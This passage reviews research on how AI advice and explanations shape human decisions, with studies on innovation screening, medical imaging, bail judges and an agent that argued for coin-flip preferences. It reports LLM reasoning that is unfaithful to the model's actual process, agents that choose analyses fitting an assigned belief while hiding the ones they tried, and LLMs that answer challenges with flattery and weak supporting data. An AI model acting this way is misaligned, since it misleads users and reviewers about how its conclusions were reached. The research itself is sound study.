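Students and online volunteers may take these tasks less seriously than people who do them for a purpose. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

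Evaluators followed the AI more often when it gave rationales than when it gave only recommendations, but their decisions were no better. They tended to go along with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, and Lane and colleagues suggest that people use a coherent story as a shortcut. Experience may not offer much protection. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, found that AI rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

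*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (August 2026), by the technology consultancy Okoone, gives more detail about what seems to be the same experiment. According to Okoone, the researchers call it a "productive override" when a person independently checks a persuasive recommendation and correctly goes against it. Explanations made these overrides less common, especially when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal. Evaluators who read its argument for rejection turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts would have kept.

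Lane and colleagues report that evaluators given an AI recommendation, with or without an explanation, did better than those working alone, whereas Okoone writes that adding an explanation removed the improvement. Both report that explanations brought no benefit over a bare recommendation. The benchmark Okoone describes is the opinion of four experts, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

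### Whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer

Researchers study how explanations affect the people who read them. They also ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the AI's answer.

Suppose the system in the support office predicts "dropout" mainly because of the student's family background, but gives the unpaid fees as the reason. This explanation is unfaithful, even if the student really owes the fees and owing them makes dropping out more likely. A faithful explanation would have included the family background, and the worker might then have rejected the prediction as unfair or irrelevant. In principle, researchers can test for this by changing the inputs. If the prediction stays the same when they remove the unpaid fees but changes when they alter the family background, the explanation is wrong about what caused the prediction.

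People can easily mistake the reasoning an LLM displays for a record of how the model worked. Sun and colleagues warn that LLM rationales can be persuasive yet unfaithful to the model's actual decision process. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this problem, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

Users of commercial products may be a further step removed, because they often see only a shortened version of the model's reasoning and generally cannot tell how much is missing. Chen and colleagues imitated this practice in the hiring experiment. They condensed the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro into three lines of argument for the same recommendation, then cut two to make a brief version. Participants who read the brief version agreed with the AI almost exactly as often as those who read all three arguments (81.3% and 81.7% in the second half).

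Other AI systems do not produce text, so a separate program generates the explanation afterwards. Researchers call these post hoc explanations. For example, the program that Matschak and colleagues used varies a car's features and records how the AI's estimate changes. In medicine, a common form is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out the case against such explanations before answering it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" and regard them as mere rationalisations of the output. The paper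 also mentions a study in which explanation programs produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

An explanation such as "The prediction depended mainly on unpaid fees" can be true and useful even though it leaves out almost everything the model computed, so Rudin's argument proves less than it may seem to. The finding about untrained models is more worrying. An untrained model has learned nothing about the task, so a reassuring explanation of its output cannot reflect any competence. If such explanations look much like those for a good model, users can learn very little from how they look.

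### The defence of post hoc explanations in medicine

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what the model does, but reply that the same is true of people's explanations of their own judgements. Doctors often explain a judgement in a way that does not match the process that produced it, and their colleagues rely on the explanation anyway. Cushman's defence of rationalisation starts from a similar observation.

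Their best evidence is Julian Senoner and colleagues' study of radiologists who looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's output came with a saliency map than when they saw the output alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is what better calibration would look like, and the opposite of the pattern in the experiment on persuasive explanations.

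Hatherley and colleagues describe other benefits. A study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found that post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. A doctor who can do this has some grasp of when the model is likely to go wrong. An explanation can also help a doctor justify a decision that drew on an AI system, when combined with information about how developers built and tested it.

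The comparison with human experts is the weakest part of the defence. Hospital staff can learn over the years which colleagues give good reasons, and a colleague who is out of their depth will often hesitate. An LLM can be equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. People also give biased and overconfident explanations, so theirs need care too, but this doesn't justify being less careful with an LLM's.

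The X-ray result is harder to dismiss, although it comes from one study, and Hatherley and colleagues call for more research into when explanations help. The map may have worked because it marks a spot on the image where the radiologist can check for a lesion, rather than having to take the map on trust. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the map faithfully shows how the model made its calculations, since an unfaithful map could still point to a lesion and a faithful one could point to a shadow that the model had misread. Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to know whether to trust the model on other patients, because a model that finds lesions by relying on something irrelevant may fail at another hospital.

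People without a radiologist's training are in a different position. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which lay people made diagnoses with AI help. When the AI was right, LLM explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4%. When it was wrong, explanations reduced their accuracy by 21.1%, compared with a reduction of 14.6% when they saw only the AI's answer. If these are percentage points relative to working alone, advice with explanations helps only if the AI is right often enough:

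13.4 × p > 21.1 × (1 − p), so p > 0.61

An AI that was right 90% of the time would therefore have made these people more accurate on average, even though they could not tell when it was wrong. The explanations would have given them a reason to defer, and deferring would usually have led them to the right answer.

### When a person can check an explanation

The best evidence on what makes the difference comes from two larger experiments by Cohen and colleagues. In one, 100 students solved picture puzzles like those described above. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In each experiment, the AI was right on six of the ten questions, and groups of 20 students saw different kinds of support along with its answer.

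| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | LLM explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
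| Logic questions | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the picture puzzles, students who read explanations were less than half as likely to recover from the AI's errors as students who saw probabilities. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, used such results to support a claim about persuasion. The August 2026 revision drops that claim and reports no statistically significant difference in recovery across the four kinds of AI support (p = 0.055).

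The revision's caution is justified. Each group had only 80 chances to recover from an error (20 students with four wrong answers each), so the percentages represent 13 recoveries with explanations and 30 with probabilities. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to catch. Final accuracy barely differed between the groups, because students with explanations agreed more often when the AI was right, which offset most of the difference in recoveries. With such small groups, a p-value of 0.055 leaves open whether explanations are harmful.

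The logic questions produced a much clearer result in the opposite direction. Students with LLM explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group. They were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the contrast may come from the form of the explanation. A logic question and its explanation are both short texts, so a student can compare each step with the passage. To check a written explanation of a picture puzzle, the student has to translate sentences about shapes back into shapes. But the two experiments also used different models, and the explanations may have differed in quality. The probabilities were also less useful for the logic questions, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The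 experiments cannot separate these possible causes.

The form of the explanation does fit the evidence from other studies, though. The radiologists and the law-test students had the relevant evidence in front of them and enough skill to judge it, and the explanation showed them where to look. The lay people making diagnoses lacked that skill. The people pricing cars could see that mileage, say, had lowered an estimate, but could not tell whether it had lowered it by the right amount. The evaluators of innovations were predicting the future, where people may have only a persuasive argument to judge by. The hiring managers could check what the AI had considered, but could not use its reasoning to find what it had missed.

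*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes "error verifiability" as a dimension for judging LLMs. This would at least separate explanations that expose mistakes from those that merely sound good.

Questioning an AI about its explanation is a poor substitute for independent evidence, though users who cannot check the explanation themselves may be tempted to do so. MIT Sloan describes research on professionals who challenged an LLM's output by asking questions or pointing out inconsistencies. The LLM's replies were persuasive. They affirmed what the professionals had said, used "we" as if the LLM and the professionals were partners, and sometimes risked introducing weakly supported data that fitted the original conclusion. The professionals could end up with additional reasons from the LLM for the same answer.

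Even a successful check may cover only part of the argument. The support worker can confirm in a minute that the student owes tuition fees, but would have to find out what happened to earlier students to know whether students who owe fees usually drop out.

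## Whether people's stated reasons reveal the AI's influence

When the support worker repeats the AI's argument about unpaid fees, a colleague may take it for the worker's own assessment. A manager who reads the student's file months later may find the same argument, with no sign that it came from an AI. The manager could ask what part the AI played, but to answer accurately, the worker would have to remember the AI's advice, recognise it as a cause of the decision and think it worth mentioning. People often fail at one or more of these steps, and the intensive-care physicians who denied that the AI had influenced them may have done so too.

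### Why people misreport the causes of their choices

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI decision support was common. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers influenced people's behaviour and then asked them to explain it. People usually gave an explanation, but it often left out the influence that the researchers knew had changed their behaviour.

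In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most people could not think of this on their own. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords moving. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

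Maier also showed some people a hint that he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that this hint had helped, and denied that the other hint, the moving cord, had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people do not observe the process that leads to a choice, so they infer a plausible cause and report that. A twirling weight, for example, seems a plausible source for the idea of a pendulum. On this account, when a cause is noticeable and seems likely to have that effect, people report it correctly because their theory happens to fit.

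Another experiment in the review involved electric shocks of increasing strength. Beforehand, the researchers gave some participants a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. The researchers expected this group to blame the pill for symptoms the shocks had caused, and so to put up with stronger shocks. The group accepted four times as much current as people who could only blame the shocks, but only three of its 12 members said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. A typical participant suggested that building radios as a boy might have got him used to shocks. When the researchers explained their theory, participants typically replied that many people probably did think that way, but that they had not.

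The researchers may have been wrong about what the participants were thinking. But as Nisbett and Wilson point out, the comparison between the groups still shows that something about the pill made a difference, and the participants did not mention it in their explanations.

In the experiment that most resembles AI advice, Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, students who agreed with each other about busing discussed it in groups of three. A fourth student, who was secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the opposite view. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters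 recalled having opposed busing. No student said the discussion had changed their mind, and some said it had supported their original position.

Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the experiments relied on unsuitable statistical tests. When these critics reanalysed one of the experiments, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own reasons. They suggested studying when people can report an influence, instead of whether people ever can.

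People can deny even an obvious influence on their decisions, so they may deny that AI advice affected them. This influence should be one of the easier ones to recognise, because people know they have seen the advice and advice is an obvious thing for a decision to depend on. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students saw property listings with prices that the researchers had altered. The altered prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Perhaps the agents' expertise gave them more respectable reasons to choose from.

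### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

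People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of cases. Including people who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more than about a quarter. In the other cases, people explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph in their hand and so could not have been the reason for their choice. The researchers found that these explanations were about as specific and confident as explanations of real choices. They call the effect choice blindness.

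The experiment shows that a specific and confident explanation can be completely wrong about what led to a choice. It differs from AI-assisted decisions in that choosing between two strangers' faces matters very little, and people would probably notice if somebody swapped a diagnosis or a loan decision. An AI adviser also does not secretly replace one decision with another. But because people's explanations can be wrong, researchers need a method that does not depend on them to find out how much an AI system influences people.

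### An AI agent whose preference depended on a coin flip

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used such a method in a randomised trial, *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Research Judgment Calls* (2026). They recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Claude Code is an AI agent, so it can answer questions and also carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and running the code for an analysis.

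The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a programme that gave farmers advice. This meant deciding how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each decision had two reasonable options. For example, The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* mentions a choice between harvest per hectare and harvest per unit of cost. A programme that persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser might look good on the first measure and poor on the second.

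The researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. They instructed the agent to argue for it without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against that option. The analysts did not know that the agent had a preference. On average, they chose the option it favoured in 86% of decisions.

### Measuring influence without a correct answer

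In the experiments on used cars and hiring, the researchers knew the right answers and could count how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not do this, because neither option was wrong. But the coin flip had nothing to do with the farms or the analysts' own opinions, so if the agent had no influence, the analysts' choices would match the coin about half the time.

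Call the two options A and B. When the agent favours A, 86% of analysts choose A. When it favours B, 86% choose B, which leaves 14% who choose A. Reversing the agent's preference therefore changes the share of analysts who choose A by 72 percentage points:

P(choose A | agent favours A) − P(choose A | agent favours B) = 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

The calculation also works when one option is more popular than the other. Suppose analysts prefer A, so 96% choose A when the agent favours it, and 76% choose B when the agent favours B, leaving 24% who still choose A. The average is still 86%, and the effect is 0.96 − 0.24 = 0.72.

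The 72 points are the difference between two agents with opposite preferences. Analysts who worked with a neutral agent, or alone, would presumably choose A at a rate somewhere in between. If they split evenly between A and B, an agent that favours A would raise A's share by 36 points, from 50% to 86%.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the level of agreement for each decision, and the same subtraction turns these figures into effects.

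| Decision | Analysts who chose the agent's option | Effect of reversing the agent's preference |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the data | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to include | 81% | 62 points |

The sample is small, at fifty people, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance. Even if each analyst's four decisions counted as a single observation, the margin of error around 86% would be about 10 percentage points, so the lower end of the range would be about 76%, still well above 50%.

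Some analysts had already stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% roughly indicates how often people change their minds for other reasons, so the agent's disagreement seems to account for most of the switching. These figures cover only some of the decisions and are less precise than the 86%, but they suggest that forming an opinion first gave the analysts limited protection against the agent's influence, as Chen and colleagues also found in their hiring experiment.

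### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent had less influence on the analysts' recommendations to the cooperative. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. With about 25 people in each group, this 18-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 27 points, so the true effect could be large or zero.

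TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports the statistical tests for the overall recommendation, which also allowed for prolonging the programme. The result was significant in the simplest analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for an effect in only one direction. The more common two-tailed tests would give p-values about twice as large, so neither result would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

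Herdağdelen and colleagues have a sensible explanation for the weaker effect. By the time the analysts made their recommendation, they had a numerical estimate of how much the programme raised productivity, and the task set a threshold of 3–4% for judging it. An analyst whose estimate was well above the threshold had little room to be swayed.

But the estimate depended on the earlier decisions. Suppose an analyst accepts the agent's argument for measuring the harvest per hectare, finds an increase of 5% and recommends expansion. The analyst could truthfully say that the recommendation followed from the data. But if the harvest per unit of cost had risen by only 2%, too little to justify expansion, the agent's argument about measurement would have decided the outcome. So the agent can influence the final recommendation even if the analyst ignores its advice on expansion.

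### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts answered questions about their choices. In at least one answer, 77% used arguments that the agent had made earlier, sometimes in almost the same words. Only 15% said that an argument had come from the AI. With about 50 people, these figures have margins of error of 12 and 10 percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap between them.

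We cannot conclude from these figures that most of the analysts were passing off the AI's reasoning as their own, or had fooled themselves into thinking it was. An analyst who hears a good argument for measuring the harvest per hectare, checks it and agrees with it has been honestly persuaded, and would naturally give that argument if asked why they used the measure. Scientists rarely mention which colleague first suggested a method, and the analysts may have thought the researchers already knew they had used Claude Code.

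Herdağdelen and colleagues also asked analysts whose judgement the final recommendation reflected, and 52% of those who answered said it was more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts' decisions about as much as those of analysts who credited it with the leading role. This is better evidence that people misjudge the AI's influence, because the analysts were asked specifically about whose judgement it was. But they were asked about the final recommendation, where the agent had less influence. An analyst who followed the agent on all four technical decisions and then applied the threshold without its help could reasonably call the recommendation their own.

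Asking people directly how much an AI influenced them does seem to reveal something about its influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about investments, asked participants how much the AI had influenced them and measured how far their choices moved towards its advice. It reports that people with less investment expertise felt more influenced than people with more, by about half a standard deviation, and that their choices also moved further, though this second difference was smaller and less certain. Even if the two measures clearly matched at the group level, that would not show that any particular person had judged the AI's influence correctly.

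### Honest persuasion by an arbitrary preference

The options in the trial were all defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent did not make a mistake. TecnoAndroid makes the related point that following a sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence. There may even have been good reasons to work with the agent. Analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked without it, and three of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11. (These groups are not comparable, because the analysts chose which to join and those who worked without AI had less experience on average.)

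The coin flip makes honest persuasion look less reassuring, because if it had landed the other way, many of the same analysts would have heard an equally honest argument for the other option, agreed with it, and later repeated it. Either argument would have been a good reason to consider its option acceptable, but not to prefer it unless the analyst had also considered the best argument for the alternative.

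Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that many experts form some of their opinions during an analysis rather than before it. If an agent argues for only one option at that point, the expert may adopt its assumptions without giving the other option enough attention. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of people using an AI agent to analyse data, is consistent with this. Participants rarely suggested an alternative method when the researchers asked what they would try next.

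The trial probably exaggerates how strongly agents influence analysts in everyday work. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences so that they could measure the effect, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that they tested only one task. They also didn't compare the agent with a human adviser. An experienced colleague arguing for one option might have persuaded just as many analysts, although colleagues don't usually choose their positions at random.

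Real AI systems may favour some options arbitrarily, even though they do not choose by coin flip. A model might favour one measure of productivity because that measure was common in its training text, even if it suits the cooperative badly, and users would have no easy way to tell.

### What a reviewer cannot see

Suppose the analyst reports measuring the harvest per hectare because land is scarce. The cooperative's director can check whether land is scarce and whether the measure makes sense. But if the analyst does not mention the agent, the director cannot tell that the agent proposed the measure, or that the analyst had originally preferred another one that nobody seriously considered. Even if the stated reasons are true and relevant, the director would not know how easily the analyst could have used the other measure.

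Different reasonable choices about how to analyse data can lead to different conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents analysed the same data after researchers had assigned them opposing beliefs about the question. In examples from political science, public health, psychology and biology, the agents reported different and often opposing conclusions. The researchers logged every step and found that, after trying various analyses, the agents tended to select a final one that fitted their assigned belief. A person who read only that final analysis would not see the others the agent had tried.

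A careful director might ask three analysts to work separately and see whether they agree. This is less useful if all three have used the same AI system. If analysts were evenly divided between two options and nothing influenced them, all three would choose the same one 25% of the time. If each worked with an agent that favoured the same option, and followed it as often as the analysts in the trial did, the figure would be:

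0.86³ + 0.14³ ≈ 0.64

The three agents would agree mostly because they shared a preference, but the director would see three sets of sound reasons and might take the agreement as strong support for the method.

Asking the analysts how confident they are would not help much, because in the trial those who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. In other settings, AI advice can make confidence misleading. TecnoAndroid also describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, who gave 3,132 people difficult questions with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Participants could always say that they did not know, but they did so far less often when they saw a suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.

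Organisations often require written reasons so that they can hold people accountable for decisions. These reasons let a reviewer judge whether a decision is defensible. To judge how much the AI influenced it, the reviewer would also need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice, what the AI recommended and which alternatives they discussed.

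## How people justify setting AI advice aside

Most of the analysts in the farming trial took the agent's advice, but people also reject AI advice and give reasons for it. Suppose two workers in the student support office each see the prediction "dropout" and overrule it. The first has just heard from the student that a grandparent will pay off the tuition debt. The second has a good feeling about the student and then, when filling in the form, notices in the family background entry that both parents have well-paid jobs. Both workers write that the family can cover the debt.

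The first worker had information the system lacked. The second decided first, then found an entry to give as the reason, but the system had already taken that entry into account. A manager reading their forms would see the same reason on both.

### Measuring the weight people give to advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves somebody. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, ask again, and calculate the weight of advice:

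weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a worker expects a student to score 40 in an exam, the AI predicts 60, and the worker settles on 45. The weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25, so the worker moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's prediction. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

A low weight is not always a mistake, because the right weight depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight is:

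(person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the worker is typically off by 10 marks and the AI by 5, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 100 / 125 = 0.8, which makes the final estimate 56. A worker who always uses 0.25 will typically be off by 7.6 marks, which is worse than the 5 marks from copying the AI. If the two error sizes are swapped, the best weight is 0.2, so 0.25 is slightly too high.

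The measure requires an estimate made before the person saw the advice. It does not work for yes-or-no decisions, where researchers instead count how often people switch their answers. It also cannot show why somebody barely changed their estimate.

### Common reasons for discounting

Many people discount advice because they are confident in their own judgement. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and found it with human advisers long before they studied AI. One explanation is that people know their own reasons but cannot see the adviser's, which applies even more when the adviser is a system whose calculations nobody can read. Another is that people start from their own estimate and adjust it too little.

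Expertise can make people more likely to set AI advice aside. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

People also reject a system because they have seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

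Later findings do not support the general dislike of algorithms that the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. The lay people in Logg and colleagues' experiments preferred algorithmic advice. In a 2018 follow-up study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A past error can also be a sensible reason for doubt. If the system misjudged a part-time student last month, the worker has some reason to question its prediction for another part-time student, but much less reason to question its other predictions.

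Advice may also conflict with what someone already believes. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) studied selective adherence, in which decision-makers follow advice when it matches their stereotypes about a group and set it aside when it does not. Members of the Dutch public showed this pattern, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, the group that selective adherence was meant to describe. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, had made officials more alert to bias.

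Finally, people claim that their case is special. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and an observer knows the professor has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. But few real exceptions are this clear, and almost every case has some unusual detail that a person could use to justify an exception.

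### A test for a justified override

Measuring whether a person's overrides make decisions more accurate across many comparable cases is a better test than the reason they give. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops such a test for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. For each defendant, judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again after release. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases.

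Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

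Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released (20%) miss court or are rearrested. If only 12 (15%) of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge's overrides raised the rate by five percentage points.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so a judge who wrongly detains somebody never finds out. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore estimate how defendants below a given score behave when released by looking at the judges who released nearly all of them.

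On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. But 10% of judges did better, so some people do know when to overrule it.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on the measures it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That arrest had no bearing on the next defendant, but an uneasy judge could easily have found something in the next file to justify detention.

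In a survey, judges who were better at overriding AI advice said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while those who were worse at it said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Stated reasons may therefore carry some information when averaged over many judges. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify who was good at overriding, and the test cannot show whether any single override was justified.

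### Rejected advice in the diagnosis of ear disease

Studies of medical images avoid the problem of missing outcomes because researchers can establish a diagnosis for every image. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 images of the ear. Each image showed chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the clinicians diagnosed the same images with an AI's answer on the screen, but without an explanation or any indication of the AI's confidence.

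The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. At the second reading, they accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were correct in 379 (96%). They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in only 33 (32%).

The clinicians chose which of the AI's answers to reject, so the 64-percentage-point difference in accuracy may partly reflect differences between the accepted and rejected cases. The rejected answers may have involved harder images, or images on which the AI was more likely to be wrong. Accepting the AI's answer in all 104 cases would not necessarily have made 96% of them correct.

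A fairer comparison would use how often the AI was right when clinicians rejected its answer. The published figures do not include this number, but they give a range for it. The AI was wrong on five of the 100 images, which makes 65 wrong answers across 13 clinicians. Clinicians accepted 16 of these, so they rejected at most 49, and the AI was right in at least 55 of the 104 rejected cases (104 − 49). It was wrong in the 33 cases where clinicians correctly rejected it, so it was right in at most 71 (104 − 33). The same calculation works for each group of clinicians.

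| Group | AI answers rejected | Clinician right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 | 11 | 13–15 |
| Senior residents | 30 | 14 | 10–16 |
| Junior residents | 48 | 8 | 32–40 |
| All | 104 | 33 | 55–71 |

Overall, rejecting the AI's answers made the diagnoses less accurate. Most of the lost accuracy came from the junior residents, who would have been right at least four times as often if they had accepted the answers they rejected. When the professors rejected the AI's answers, they did only slightly worse than the AI, and the senior residents may have done slightly better.

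The clinicians could tell to some extent when the AI was likely to be wrong. Somewhere between 32% and 47% of the answers they rejected were wrong, compared with 4% of those they accepted. But they could not tell well enough to improve on an AI that was right 95% of the time.

These results depend on very few images, because all 33 correct rejections came from the five that the AI got wrong. Yi and colleagues also excluded every image on which two experts disagreed, which may have removed the difficult cases where an experienced clinician's override would be most useful.

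The three-month gap between readings also makes it hard to tell when clinicians were rejecting the AI's advice. In 33 assessments, a clinician's first answer was correct and the AI agreed with it, but the clinician's second answer was wrong. The AI can hardly have caused these changes, so clinicians' answers seem to vary from one reading to the next. Some of the 104 "rejections" may reflect the same variation rather than a decision to overrule the AI. The study did not examine how clinicians weighed the advice, so it cannot show whether those who overruled the AI relied on knowledge it lacked or justified their decision afterwards.

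### Doctors who kept their first diagnosis

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) gives a little more information about why people set AI advice aside. The study concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which changes to the lining of the lower gullet can lead to cancer. It analysed how 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gullet with a camera, judged 96 videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas.

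In 165 of 1,034 decisions (15.95%), the endoscopists disregarded correct guidance from the AI and gave a wrong diagnosis. In 154 of these, they kept to a wrong diagnosis they had made without the AI. The other 11 are hard to describe as a preference for their own judgement, because their diagnosis without the AI had been correct and the AI had supported it.

According to the published counts, the endoscopists overrode the AI 220 times and were right in only 55 of these cases. The 16% figure alone could not show that they were usually wrong to override it, because they might have caught even more of its mistakes. The AI alone was right in 85% of the decisions, compared with 74% for endoscopists with its help and 69% for those without it. Those with its help also failed to correct 64% of its errors, so the same group both over-relied and under-relied on it.

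Roser and colleagues attribute the rejection of the AI's guidance to algorithm aversion, and suggest that experienced endoscopists were especially reluctant to trust the AI. The experts reported more confidence than the non-experts, whether or not they performed better. But both groups disregarded correct guidance in about 16% of their decisions. When they overruled the AI, the experts were right 23% of the time and the non-experts 26%. With only four experts, the study could not detect a small difference, but it found no sign that the experts' confidence helped them choose when to overrule the AI.

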